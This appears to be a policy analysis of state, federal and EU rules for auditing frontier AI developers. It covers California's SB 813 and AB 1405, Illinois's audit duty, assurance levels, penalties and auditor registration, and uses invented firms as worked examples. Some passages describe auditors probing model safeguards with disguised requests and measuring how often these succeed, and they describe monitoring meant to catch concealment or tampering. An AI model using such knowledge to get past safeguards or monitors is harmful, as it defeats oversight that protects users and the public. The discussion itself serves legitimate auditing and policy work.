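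A company can also fail the minimum standard despite a good outcome. Suppose Northway had released its third model two days before the committee met, and the model turned out to have excellent safeguards. Northway would still fail, and it should, because a company that skips its review may be less lucky with its next model.

The pass mark in the advanced column also needs a justification, because ten successes in 1,000 attempts is less strict than it sounds. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of working, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A sensible standard would therefore also test whether Northway notices and blocks users who keep trying. The commission could have published the method and the pass mark while auditors kept the disguised requests secret, since developers would have trained their models to refuse any requests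 that were published. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors work in test environments where the company cannot watch.

### The arguments for an upper level

The main argument for two levels of standards is that a careful developer needs a believable way to prove it is careful. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, made this point to the Assembly committee. Brundage and colleagues explain that a responsible developer pays for extra testing, while a less cautious rival can make the same safety claims at little cost. If customers can't tell the two apart, the responsible developer gets nothing for the extra expense. An audit against the legal minimum doesn't solve this, because both companies may pass.

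Some evidence suggests customers would value the information. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office cites a finding that nearly six in ten Americans lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That doesn't show that they would choose a product because an auditor had assessed it, but hospitals and banks might well do so because they have to justify what they buy.

An upper level also leaves room for practice to improve. SB 813 tied the minimum to existing state law, so its requirements could rise only when the Legislature passed a new law. The commission could have revised an advanced standard whenever testers found a better method. When Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced the two-level plan, it compared the plan to the LEED rating system for green buildings and to electrical and mechanical standards. LEED has four levels, from Certified to Platinum, so a builder who has reached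 the lowest still has a reason to do more. Electrical standards, which private bodies write, improve practice when states and cities turn them into binding building codes. SB 813 had no procedure for moving a proven practice from the advanced level to the minimum, so the Legislature would have had to do so case by case.

### The arguments against an upper level

TechNet objected to a "state-specific definition" of what substantially exceeds compliance. It was mainly worried about conflict with other states, but the phrase is also hard to apply within California. If a law capped error rates at 5 percent, a system with a 1 percent rate would clearly exceed the requirement, but it is much less clear what it means to substantially exceed a duty to publish a document and follow it.

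SB 53 makes the problem worse because each developer writes the promises that become its legal minimum, so a company that promises little can exceed its minimum easily. Taken literally, "substantially exceeds" would reward the company with the weaker framework. The commission could have avoided this by setting the advanced pass mark directly, as in the Northway example, instead of comparing each company to its own promises. The July requirement for objective criteria pointed toward this approach. A direct pass mark would work for things auditors can measure repeatedly, such as how often a safeguard fails, but less well for rare catastrophes.

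TechNet's worry about conflicting state definitions is most justified where following one state's best practice would break another's. One state might want developers to keep users' conversations for a year so that investigators can trace misuse, while another might want them deleted after 30 days to protect privacy. More often, though, a company would have to run two sets of tests, which is expensive but possible. Because the advanced standards were voluntary, a company could also have skipped a state's and lost only the recognition that came with it.

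TechNet also warned that SB 813 would conflict with AB 2023 and SB 1119, two bills then before the Legislature that had their own audit requirements. TechNet described them as rules for frontier models, but the Assembly committee's staff said they were about companion chatbots, so the overlap was narrower than TechNet suggested. A company that both trained a frontier model and ran a companion chatbot might still have faced two audits with different criteria.

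A more serious risk is that companies will use an advanced assessment as a marketing label, both in procurement and in advertising that their product is the safest. A company could pay for an assessment of its most cautious product and cite the result when advertising any of its products, or keep citing it after changing the product. SB 813's protection against this was a notice on the agency's website that publishing a standard did not mean the state endorsed any AI system, which few customers would have read. BSA later argued that the state's designation of IVOs can itself convey credibility to customers, courts and the public. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, and it would rather companies assessed their own high-risk systems, but it is right that a disclaimer won't stop people from reading a state designation as approval.

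A better safeguard is to attach each result to a named version of a system and have it expire. The January 2026 version of SB 813 came close to this. It required each prospective IVO to explain how long its certificates would last and how large an update would trigger a new assessment. The June version dropped that requirement along with the certificates, even though an advanced assessment needed an expiry rule just as much. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. An upper level would have given companies a reason to do more than the law requires. That would probably have made it worth having with an expiry rule, but without one the marketing problem could easily have outweighed the benefit.

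### What survives in the enacted laws

The enacted laws contain neither a minimum nor an advanced standard, but they define what an auditor examines. SB 813's definition of a covered audit changed three times in under three months, and each version assigned the auditor a different task. The table applies each version to Northway.

| Version of SB 813 | What counted as a covered audit | What it would mean for Northway |
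|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | A check that a system complies with state law, or an assessment against an advanced standard | Compliance check, or a test of the model's safeguards |
| July 2026 | An assessment against a minimum or an advanced standard | A check of the release review, or a test of the model's safeguards |
| 24 August 2026 | A check that a system meets the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law | Very little, since SB 53 sets no such requirements for the model itself |
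| Enacted, September 2026 | A check of the internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law | A check of the release review |

AB 1405 uses the same enacted definition. An earlier version of the bill covered only audits that a state statute required. It would have applied to almost no audits, because in July 2026 no California statute required an independent audit of an AI system. The final wording also covers voluntary audits that examine legally required controls.

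The word "necessary" limits which controls the auditor checks. Northway's safety committee is included because Northway promised the committee's review in its framework and SB 53 requires it to keep that promise. The auditor does not check a useful control that Northway runs but never promised, unless another law requires it. This gives developers a small incentive to promise less, since each promise they remove from their frameworks leaves the auditor one fewer thing to check.

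The enacted laws are clearer than the July redraft on whether controls must work. Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe whether the company "implemented and adhered to" the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope, so it isn't enough for a protocol to exist. SB 813's criteria for advanced standards had used almost the same words but referred to "appropriate" protocols, an adjective AB 1405 leaves out. The auditor therefore has to report whether Northway followed its procedure, but doesn't have to judge whether the procedure was any good.

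An IVO's work now includes judging the risk itself. The June bill would have required an IVO to be able to verify that a system had achieved, and would maintain, an appropriate level of risk. The enacted law requires expertise in assessing risks and in identifying the "metrics and methodologies" for doing so. Each applicant names its own methods but doesn't have to specify an acceptable level of risk. The January version would have required applicants to propose a definition of acceptable risk, measurable indicators, target levels for those indicators and the data behind the targets.

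An IVO could report that 120 of 1,000 disguised requests defeated Northway's safeguards, and leave the reader to decide whether 120 is too many. That is defensible while experts disagree about acceptable risk, because a measurement is better than an arbitrary verdict. But a measurement alone is less useful to a hospital or school district deciding whether to buy the product. BSA complained in August that the bill had no meaningful criteria for judging whether an IVO's methods were technically sound. The final amendments did not add any, though the Government Operations Agency can do so when it writes its own criteria.

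The agency will also have to deal with an apparent conflict within SB 813, which defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But another clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. A laboratory that only measures what models can do seems to qualify under that clause but not under the definition. The Legislature presumably wanted such laboratories to take part, since they have much of the expertise an IVO needs.

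### Limited and reasonable assurance

A pass mark sets how well a company has to do, but not how thoroughly the auditor has to check. Accountants handle thoroughness through levels of assurance, which describe how confident the auditor is entitled to be in the conclusion.

In a review of a company's accounts, an accountant gives limited assurance. The accountant mainly questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports finding no sign that the accounts need a material correction. In a full audit, the accountant gives reasonable assurance. The accountant inspects records, confirms balances with banks, perhaps watches staff count the stock, and then gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and a full audit can miss a skilful fraud.

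Either level could apply to Northway's release review. With limited assurance, the auditor might read the framework, interview the committee and report finding no sign that Northway had released a model without approval. With reasonable assurance, the auditor would match every release to a dated approval and a test log, and state that Northway had approved all three models before release. The pass mark is the same in each case, but only the second auditor would be likely to notice a missing approval.

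AB 1405 lets licensed accountants satisfy the law by following their profession's attestation standards, which allow for both limited and reasonable assurance. Two registered auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both call the result a covered AI audit. But the law requires the report to disclose the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the evidence, so a careful reader should be able to tell the two audits apart.

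### Assurance levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. The lower levels are meant to catch mistakes and negligence, and the higher levels are meant to catch deliberate deception as well. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, and one works for Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, so some of them have an interest in demand for deeper audits. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

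| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees and does | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests several versions of a model from outside, with safety filters on and off; reads some internal documents and interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
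| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Gets partial access to the model's internals, logs and decision records; repeats some of the company's tests; checks that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas outside the sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Has full access to all models and may examine any decision; monitors the company continuously | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
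| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Uses tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

AAL-1, the lowest level of the scale, borrows from accounting. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not count it as an audit, because the auditor takes so much of what the company says on trust. AAL-4, the highest level, resembles the checks that states use to verify arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

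AAL-2 is the natural choice for Northway's release review. In one of the paper's sample conclusions at that level, the auditor has reproduced the company's tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". An AAL-1 auditor might accept the committee's account of what it did. An AAL-2 auditor would check the records but still assume that Northway was not actively lying, so a carefully backdated approval could go undetected. An AAL-3 auditor would see the committee's decisions as it made them, which would make backdating much harder.

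A useful audit result needs both a standard and an assurance level. SB 813's two standards set how much is required of a company, while assurance levels describe how confident an auditor can be that the company met those requirements. A three-week AAL-1 assessment might find that a model meets an advanced standard, but the evidence would be weak. An AAL-3 audit against the minimum standard could show almost beyond doubt that a company had kept its promises, even if it had promised little. The mid-2026 versions of SB 813 described how demanding the standards should be but did not require any particular level of confidence that a company had met them.

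The AAL scale has its own weakness, because it combines confidence with scope. At higher levels, the auditor looks harder and at more of the company. Accountants can give reasonable assurance about a single figure, but a customer who wanted near-certainty about only Northway's release review would find no level on the scale that quite fits. Brundage and colleagues have a good reason for combining the two, since abstraction errors come from looking too narrowly, but a standard setter could avoid the confusion by stating scope and confidence separately.

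"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper, recommends that every frontier developer have at least an audit at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) and that the most advanced developers soon move up to AAL-2. It describes AAL-1 as already achievable and projects that AAL-2 will become practical by the middle of 2026, given investment in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. It projects AAL-3 for early 2027 and AAL-4 for late 2027 at best. Cost should not be the main obstacle to AAL-2 for the developers that California's SB 53 covers most heavily, since each has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a $1 million audit would take less than 0.2 percent of it. Getting those developers to show an outsider their logs and decision records may be harder.

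## Deciding who must be audited and what a passed audit is worth in law

An auditor can read a developer's logs and decision records only if the developer hands them over. A state can let companies decide whether to be audited, reward those that agree, or require audits. SB 813 initially offered a generous reward but ended up making audits voluntary, while Illinois made them compulsory.

A voluntary system works when a company depends on someone who insists on an audit. A hospital might refuse to buy a diagnostic system without one, or an insurer might charge more to cover an unaudited one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the committee's staff, suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive. But the companies most likely to volunteer are those that expect to do well, and buyers can't tell whether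 a company without an audit is hiding a problem or saving money. A developer whose customers don't ask for an audit also has little reason to pay for one.

### SB 813 and the injured plaintiff

In California, a person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injury. The threat of such lawsuits gives companies a financial reason to be careful. In 2025, SB 813 offered developers relief from that threat if they obtained a certificate.

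The March 2025 version created an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves every part of it. The defendant would only have had to show that a multistakeholder regulatory organisation (MRO), a private certifying body, had certified the model or application at the time of the injury. The only exception was intentional misconduct, which is very hard to prove.

The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys a certified driving application for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could have proved that the company was careless and still recovered nothing from either the company or the developer.

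This is why critics called the bill a liability shield. The staff thought the bill would discourage companies like the fleet operator from looking for dangers, because knowing about a danger would make it harder to deny intent. Developers would have had little reason to do more than the certificate required. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute imagined an armed AI drone accidentally bringing down an airliner. The drone's developer would have kept its protection even if the Attorney General was already moving to revoke the MRO's designation.

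The bill's findings argued the opposite, that less risk of litigation would encourage investment and that legal rewards would attract companies to a system that demanded "heightened care". This reasoning holds only if the certificate is a good guide to safety, and no certifier can foresee every fault in a system that people use in unpredictable ways. A defence limited to the risks the MRO had tested would have been easier to justify.

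For the committee's hearing on 29 April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care until the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

The pedestrian's family would have been much better off under this version. The presumption protected only developers, so the fleet company would have faced an ordinary negligence claim. Against the developer, the family could have used any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption, such as test records showing that the developer knew about the fault. As plaintiffs, they would have had to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption would have mattered most to victims with little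 evidence beyond the accident itself, from which a jury can sometimes infer carelessness.

Staff at the Appropriations Committee still described the bill as a shield. They warned that the presumption could make trials more complex, at a cost of about $10,500 in court staff for each eight-hour day. (They also thought it might encourage more people to sue, which is hard to square with a rule that favours defendants.)

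McNerney dropped the presumption in January 2026 and added a much weaker rule in July, which remained in the enacted law. If a plaintiff sues over harm from the way someone built, changed or used an AI system, an audit's adherence to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text CalMatters reproduces. A jury can hear about the audit and decide how much it proves. Under another clause, failing to meet a standard is not enough on its own to make a company liable.

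The rule applies whatever the audit's result, so a developer can present an audit as a sign of care, and a plaintiff can bring up a bad one. A company that commissions an audit, learns of a weakness and does nothing has created good evidence against itself. Some lawyers may therefore advise their clients not to commission audits, which is an awkward effect in a law that relies on companies volunteering.

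It is also unclear which standards will count, because the Government Operations Agency has to identify standards only for choosing IVOs, and may take until 2028 to do so. Until then, a developer can offer an audit as evidence under ordinary court rules, without the help of this clause.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards. The final clause comes close to making that view law. A developer that passes an audit in California can therefore show the result to a jury, but gains little else from it.

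The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the more generous version of the bill, which still offered the affirmative defence. The California Chamber doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise to choose MROs and found terms such as "heightened care" too vague. It and TechNet worried that MROs would leave out industry's views. Near-immunity did not make up for companies' distrust of the certifier, so a state that wants to reward audits probably has to settle who the auditors are first.

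### The Illinois duty

Illinois requires large frontier developers to be audited but gives them no legal benefit for passing. The requirement comes from SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its thresholds are the same as SB 53's, at more than 10^26 training operations and over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates.

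From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. A company that first crosses the thresholds after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the Act that covers frontier AI frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements about risk. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so on a strict reading the auditor need not check them, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act generally.

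The Act sets no date for finishing the first audit. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began work that day would have no record of compliance with the Illinois requirement to review. Companies that have followed a framework under SB 53 since 2026 will have older records. The first public reports will probably appear in late 2028 or in 2029.

The public should know earlier which companies face an audit. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

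Only the Attorney General can sue over the more serious violations. These include failing to have the audit, failing to publish a required document, making false statements about risk, failing to report a critical safety incident and breaking the developer's own framework. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act gives nobody else a right to sue under it, but it leaves other legal remedies intact, so an injured person could still bring a negligence claim. Passing the audit would give a developer no special protection against that claim.

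A bad audit does not stop a developer from releasing models. The auditor has to describe any material departure from the requirements and recommend improvements, and the Attorney General gets a redacted copy of the report. If the report shows that the developer broke its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty for the breach.

The revenue threshold spares small companies the expense of an audit, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its sales. A start-up with few customers and billions of dollars from investors could train the most capable model in the world without Illinois requiring an audit, because investment doesn't count as revenue. A better test might count spending on computing as well as revenue.

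LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The House voted only 16 days after the first floor amendment. The bill passed even though the Trump administration opposes state laws regulating AI developers.

### A worked example: is Tallgrass covered?

*The company and figures in this example are invented.* Tallgrass sells an AI model to customers in Illinois. It trained the model in 2026 using 8 × 10^25 operations, which is under the threshold. Its revenue that year was $310 million. In October 2027 it improves the model with reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers), which uses another 3 × 10^25 operations.

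| Date | What has changed | Is Tallgrass covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2027 | Nothing yet | No: the model is below the computing threshold |
| 31 October 2027 | Total training reaches 1.1 × 10^26 operations | It is a frontier developer, but not a large one, because its 2026 revenue was only $310 million |
| 1 January 2028 | The previous year is now 2027, when Tallgrass earned $420 million and its affiliate $130 million, or $550 million together | It is a large frontier developer and must have a published framework |
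| 31 March 2028 | 90 days have passed | It must now hire an auditor every year |

Without the affiliate, Tallgrass would not have needed an audit. Tallgrass gets no grace period for its framework, so it has to prepare the framework before it has finished counting its 2027 revenue. If its revenue fell to $480 million in 2028, it would stop being a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, even if the model stayed on sale. If it crossed the threshold again later, it would not get a second 90-day grace period, because the Act counts the 90 days from the day a developer *first* qualifies.

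If Tallgrass ignored the audit requirement, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation, or about 0.18 percent of its $550 million revenue. A later violation could cost $3 million, or about 0.55 percent. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, so skipping the first audit might cost Tallgrass no more than having it done. Skipping three could cost $7 million if the court treated each year as a separate violation and imposed the maximum each time, whereas three audits might cost $3 million.

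The penalty matters even less to a very large developer. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, $3 million is 0.006 percent of that revenue, or about half an hour's sales. Illinois probably has to rely on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit and the company's desire to keep the goodwill of customers and regulators. These pressures are real, but they weaken when a company decides that it can't delay a release.

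### The federal proposals

Illinois might not keep its audit requirement for long, because Congress can preempt state laws, which means replacing them with a federal one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, would preempt some state laws for three years. It would override laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

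The draft would also require more auditing than Illinois does. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a large frontier developer would have to retain a federally licensed IVO twice a year to check compliance and assess whether the developer's framework, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. In the earlier example, Northway's safety committee followed its own rules but relied on tests that were too easy. An Illinois auditor could report that the company had complied, while a federal IVO would be expected to point out the weak tests.

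Penalties could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. That is about two-thirds of Tallgrass's revenue but only 0.7 percent of the $50 billion company's. Even so, a developer of any size would find it hard to treat the federal penalty as an ordinary expense.

Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. The draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. The effect on California's new auditor laws is harder to predict. SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly regulate auditors, so they might survive, but AB 1405 covers audits of controls that state law requires. If SB 53 no longer applied, registered auditors would have much less to audit.

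The main objection to the bill was that it would preempt state law. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its focus on catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection to justify stopping states from acting. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

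The objectors have a point about timing. If Congress stopped the states from requiring audits for three years and the federal agency took two years to license its first IVOs, developers could go most of that period without any compulsory audit. Congress could avoid this by leaving the Illinois audit requirement in force until licensed IVOs were ready to do audits.

On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. Its five original cosponsors include Trahan and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Developers' duties would depend on their size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. In a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill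 to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors promise uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which suggests that preemption is still part of the plan.

Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. They were competing with dozens of other AI bills across the two chambers, according to a mid-September count in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

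### Avoiding a second audit

Illinois prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with equivalent federal rules instead of its own. Its emergency management agency must publish a list of federal laws, regulations or guidance that qualify. To get onto the list, a federal rule must:

- require incident reporting at least as strict as Illinois's, though the reports need not go to Illinois
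- aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way
- require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's

A developer that wants to use this route declares this to the agency. It then counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal rule, and if it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks the Illinois Act. Illinois could therefore still punish a developer if federal officials were slow to act.

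No federal rule seems likely to qualify yet. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating government reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary. Latham & Watkins think a future federal framework with audits and incident reports could meet the conditions. The Great American AI Act might well meet them, but it would also override the Illinois Act for three years, and the equivalence rule would have no effect during that time. The rule would be more useful if Congress required audits without preempting state law.

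California's SB 813 gives developers little protection against duplicate audits. It requires the Government Operations Agency to accept existing reports, assessments and audits that satisfy "the requirements of this section". When McNerney added that language in July 2026, the section covered the standards for auditing AI systems. Since the August amendments, it has covered only how organisations apply to become IVOs. The clause could spare an applicant from having its competence checked twice, but it does little for a developer that has already paid for an Illinois audit. This hardly matters for now, because SB 813 doesn't require developers to be audited. A future Californian audit law would need its own rule on accepting audits from other states.

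A developer could probably use much of the same work in several states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois have already created a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere. This is truer of published frameworks than of audits, which only Illinois requires. But the developer probably uses the framework examined by an Illinois auditor nationwide, so customers in other states will also benefit from the report.

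### External evaluation in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Act does not itself require outside evaluators. The provisions for them are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

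By signing, a company promises to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

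The second exception makes sense while there are few evaluators, though a company could abuse it by searching half-heartedly. Illinois has no equivalent, so a developer that can't find a competent auditor in 2028 will be in violation. That puts more pressure on developers to help the profession grow, but it also tempts them to hire someone barely qualified.

A company can decline to sign the code, but it must persuade the Commission that it complies in some other way. Accepting outside evaluation therefore gives a company an easier relationship with the regulator, but doesn't affect an injured person's claim against it. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 500 times the top penalty in Illinois.

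### California's earlier attempts to require audits

California's legislators have tried many times to require AI audits. By July 2026, none of their bills had become law with the requirement intact, according to the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee. SB 53 and the companion chatbot law, SB 243, lost their audit requirements before passage. SB 503, on biased health-care systems, lost its requirement while still before the Assembly. AB 1064, on chatbots for children, also lost its requirement, and Governor Newsom vetoed what remained. AB 1018, which covers automated decisions in areas such as jobs and housing, still had an audit requirement but was awaiting a Senate vote.

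Two more bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would have required operators of companion chatbots to have an annual independent audit. To address the lack of auditing standards, they would have required the Attorney General to write professional standards for the auditors. The Attorney General could also have shared information from the audit reports with other agencies and public prosecutors. Both bills were still moving through the Legislature on 1 July 2026. The session ended on 31 August, and it remains unclear whether either became law with its audit requirement.

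The committee's staff based their explanation for this record on the trade associations' letter opposing AB 1405. The associations called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to hold recognised credentials, owe a duty of confidentiality and face legal consequences for misconduct. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. On this view, SB 813 and AB 1405 make it easier for a later law to require audits.

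The lack of an auditing profession may partly explain why California's bills kept failing, but it can't be the whole reason, because Illinois passed its requirement with no registry, no licensing system and almost no opposition. Some of the resistance in California was probably to the audits themselves.

### What developers, trade associations and safety groups want

Anthropic proposed the most demanding system alongside Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI policy. Developers would have six months after a law's enactment to start working with a qualified independent evaluator, compared with almost 18 in Illinois. The evaluator would examine the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, then state in a published review whether the report was rigorous and whether it disagreed with the report's main claims. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets and security matters confidential,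 but could otherwise publish criticism freely.

An Illinois auditor says whether the developer did what it promised. The evaluator Anthropic proposes would give a second opinion on how dangerous the models are, which is more useful to the public but requires much more skill. Anthropic therefore also wants the government to publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and help to fund them, so that they don't depend on any one developer. Amodei wants a power to block releases, which would go further.

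The proposal also benefits Anthropic commercially, because a developer that already pays for outside tests gains when the law makes its competitors pay for them too. This interest is a reason to look closely at which companies and risks the rules would cover, though it does not justify dismissing the proposal.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI also belongs to BSA, a trade association that would rather companies assessed their own high-risk systems. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because auditors under SB 315 test a developer against a framework it wrote itself, so supporting the law doesn't commit a company to accepting an outsider's verdict on its models. Developers can also easily afford the penalties, and the largest ones already have such frameworks because of SB 53.

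The trade associations want recognised standards and accountable auditors in place before audits become mandatory. This would avoid a rush of poor audits, but the industry could keep delaying the requirement by calling the existing standards inadequate.

Safety and consumer groups mostly want binding duties, but they disagree about the steps toward them. The Alliance for Secure AI backed SB 813's voluntary standards as a basis for later rules. The coalition that opposed the 2025 liability shield thought it best to regulate AI like other products that can do substantial harm.

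Few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy, so waiting for a mature profession before requiring audits could mean waiting indefinitely. But if the requirement comes first, developers will have only inexperienced auditors to choose from and no agreed way to tell which are good. Illinois's delay until 2028 is a reasonable compromise because it promises auditors paying clients and gives them time to prepare. It would be better if Illinois had also used the time to define "demonstrated competence", the Act's test for an auditor.

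## Admitting auditors and testing their qualifications

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not assign anyone to check it before they start work. The developer picks the auditor, and the state would probably review that choice only if something went wrong. California will keep a list of auditors and separately recognise a few as experts, and Virginia considered licensing auditors. These arrangements differ mainly in how much an authority finds out about an auditor in advance.

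### Registration, designation, licensing and accreditation

| Form of admission | What someone checks beforehand | Can an auditor work without it? | What the public may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Whether the auditor has supplied the required information | Depends on the law | Who the auditor is and where to complain, but nothing about quality |
| Designation | Whether the auditor meets criteria that a public authority has published | Usually | The authority thought the auditor good enough for a particular role |
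| Licence | Whether the auditor meets the legal conditions for doing the work, often including exams and experience | No | The auditor met a minimum when it was admitted |
| Accreditation | Whether the auditor's staff and procedures are competent and impartial, often by watching them work | Usually, unless a law or a customer insists on it | An outside expert found the auditor capable of a named kind of work |

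California's AB 1405 creates a "registry" of auditors that works partly like a licensing scheme. Only registered auditors may carry out a covered AI audit, which is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, but they register by filling in forms.

This combination could mislead customers. Registered auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, and a number issued by the State of California looks like a qualification. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement, but only on its own website. Requiring the same statement in the advertisements would be better.

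### California's registry step by step

The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, set an annual fee and create a way for people to report misconduct. According to the enacted text on CalMatters, an auditor that wants to register must give the agency:

- its business name and contact details
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts covered audits
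- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure

The operating procedure is the most informative item. It must refer to any standards the auditor applies, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization or the accounting profession, and explain the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. For example, an auditor that claims its tests catch 95 percent of unsafe answers would have to say how it knows. An auditor that makes no such claims doesn't have to explain any, so the rule is most demanding for the auditors that are most open about their methods.

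The agency then issues a unique registration number and publishes what the auditor filed. Auditors may redact trade secrets from the operating procedure, and must send corrections within 90 days of any change that makes the published information materially wrong.

AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to check whether the filing is true or the methods are sound, and it gives no grounds for rejecting an auditor that files everything. Its competence rule applies to each audit, not to admission. The people assigned to an audit must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do it competently, including any specialised expertise. The agency would normally learn that a team fell short only when someone complained, and could then remove the auditor. The agency may also adopt further professional standards, which could specify what an auditor of frontier models has to know.

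The fee could matter more than the paperwork. It cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but that cost may be high. In August 2025 the agency told the Legislature that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee analysis. If the final version costs $5 million a year and fees have to cover all of it, each auditor would pay $5,000 a year if 1,000 enrolled, or $100,000 if only 50 did. A large accounting firm could afford the higher fee, but a small nonprofit might not. The law allows lower fees if the Legislature pays part of the cost, and a scheme meant to attract new auditors probably needs that subsidy in its first years.

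The start date is also awkward, because the agency begins issuing registration numbers on 1 January 2029, the same day the ban on unregistered audits begins. An auditor partway through an audit would have to register that day or stop work. The agency could avoid this by accepting applications in 2028 and issuing the first batch of numbers on the day the ban starts.

### Becoming an independent verification organisation

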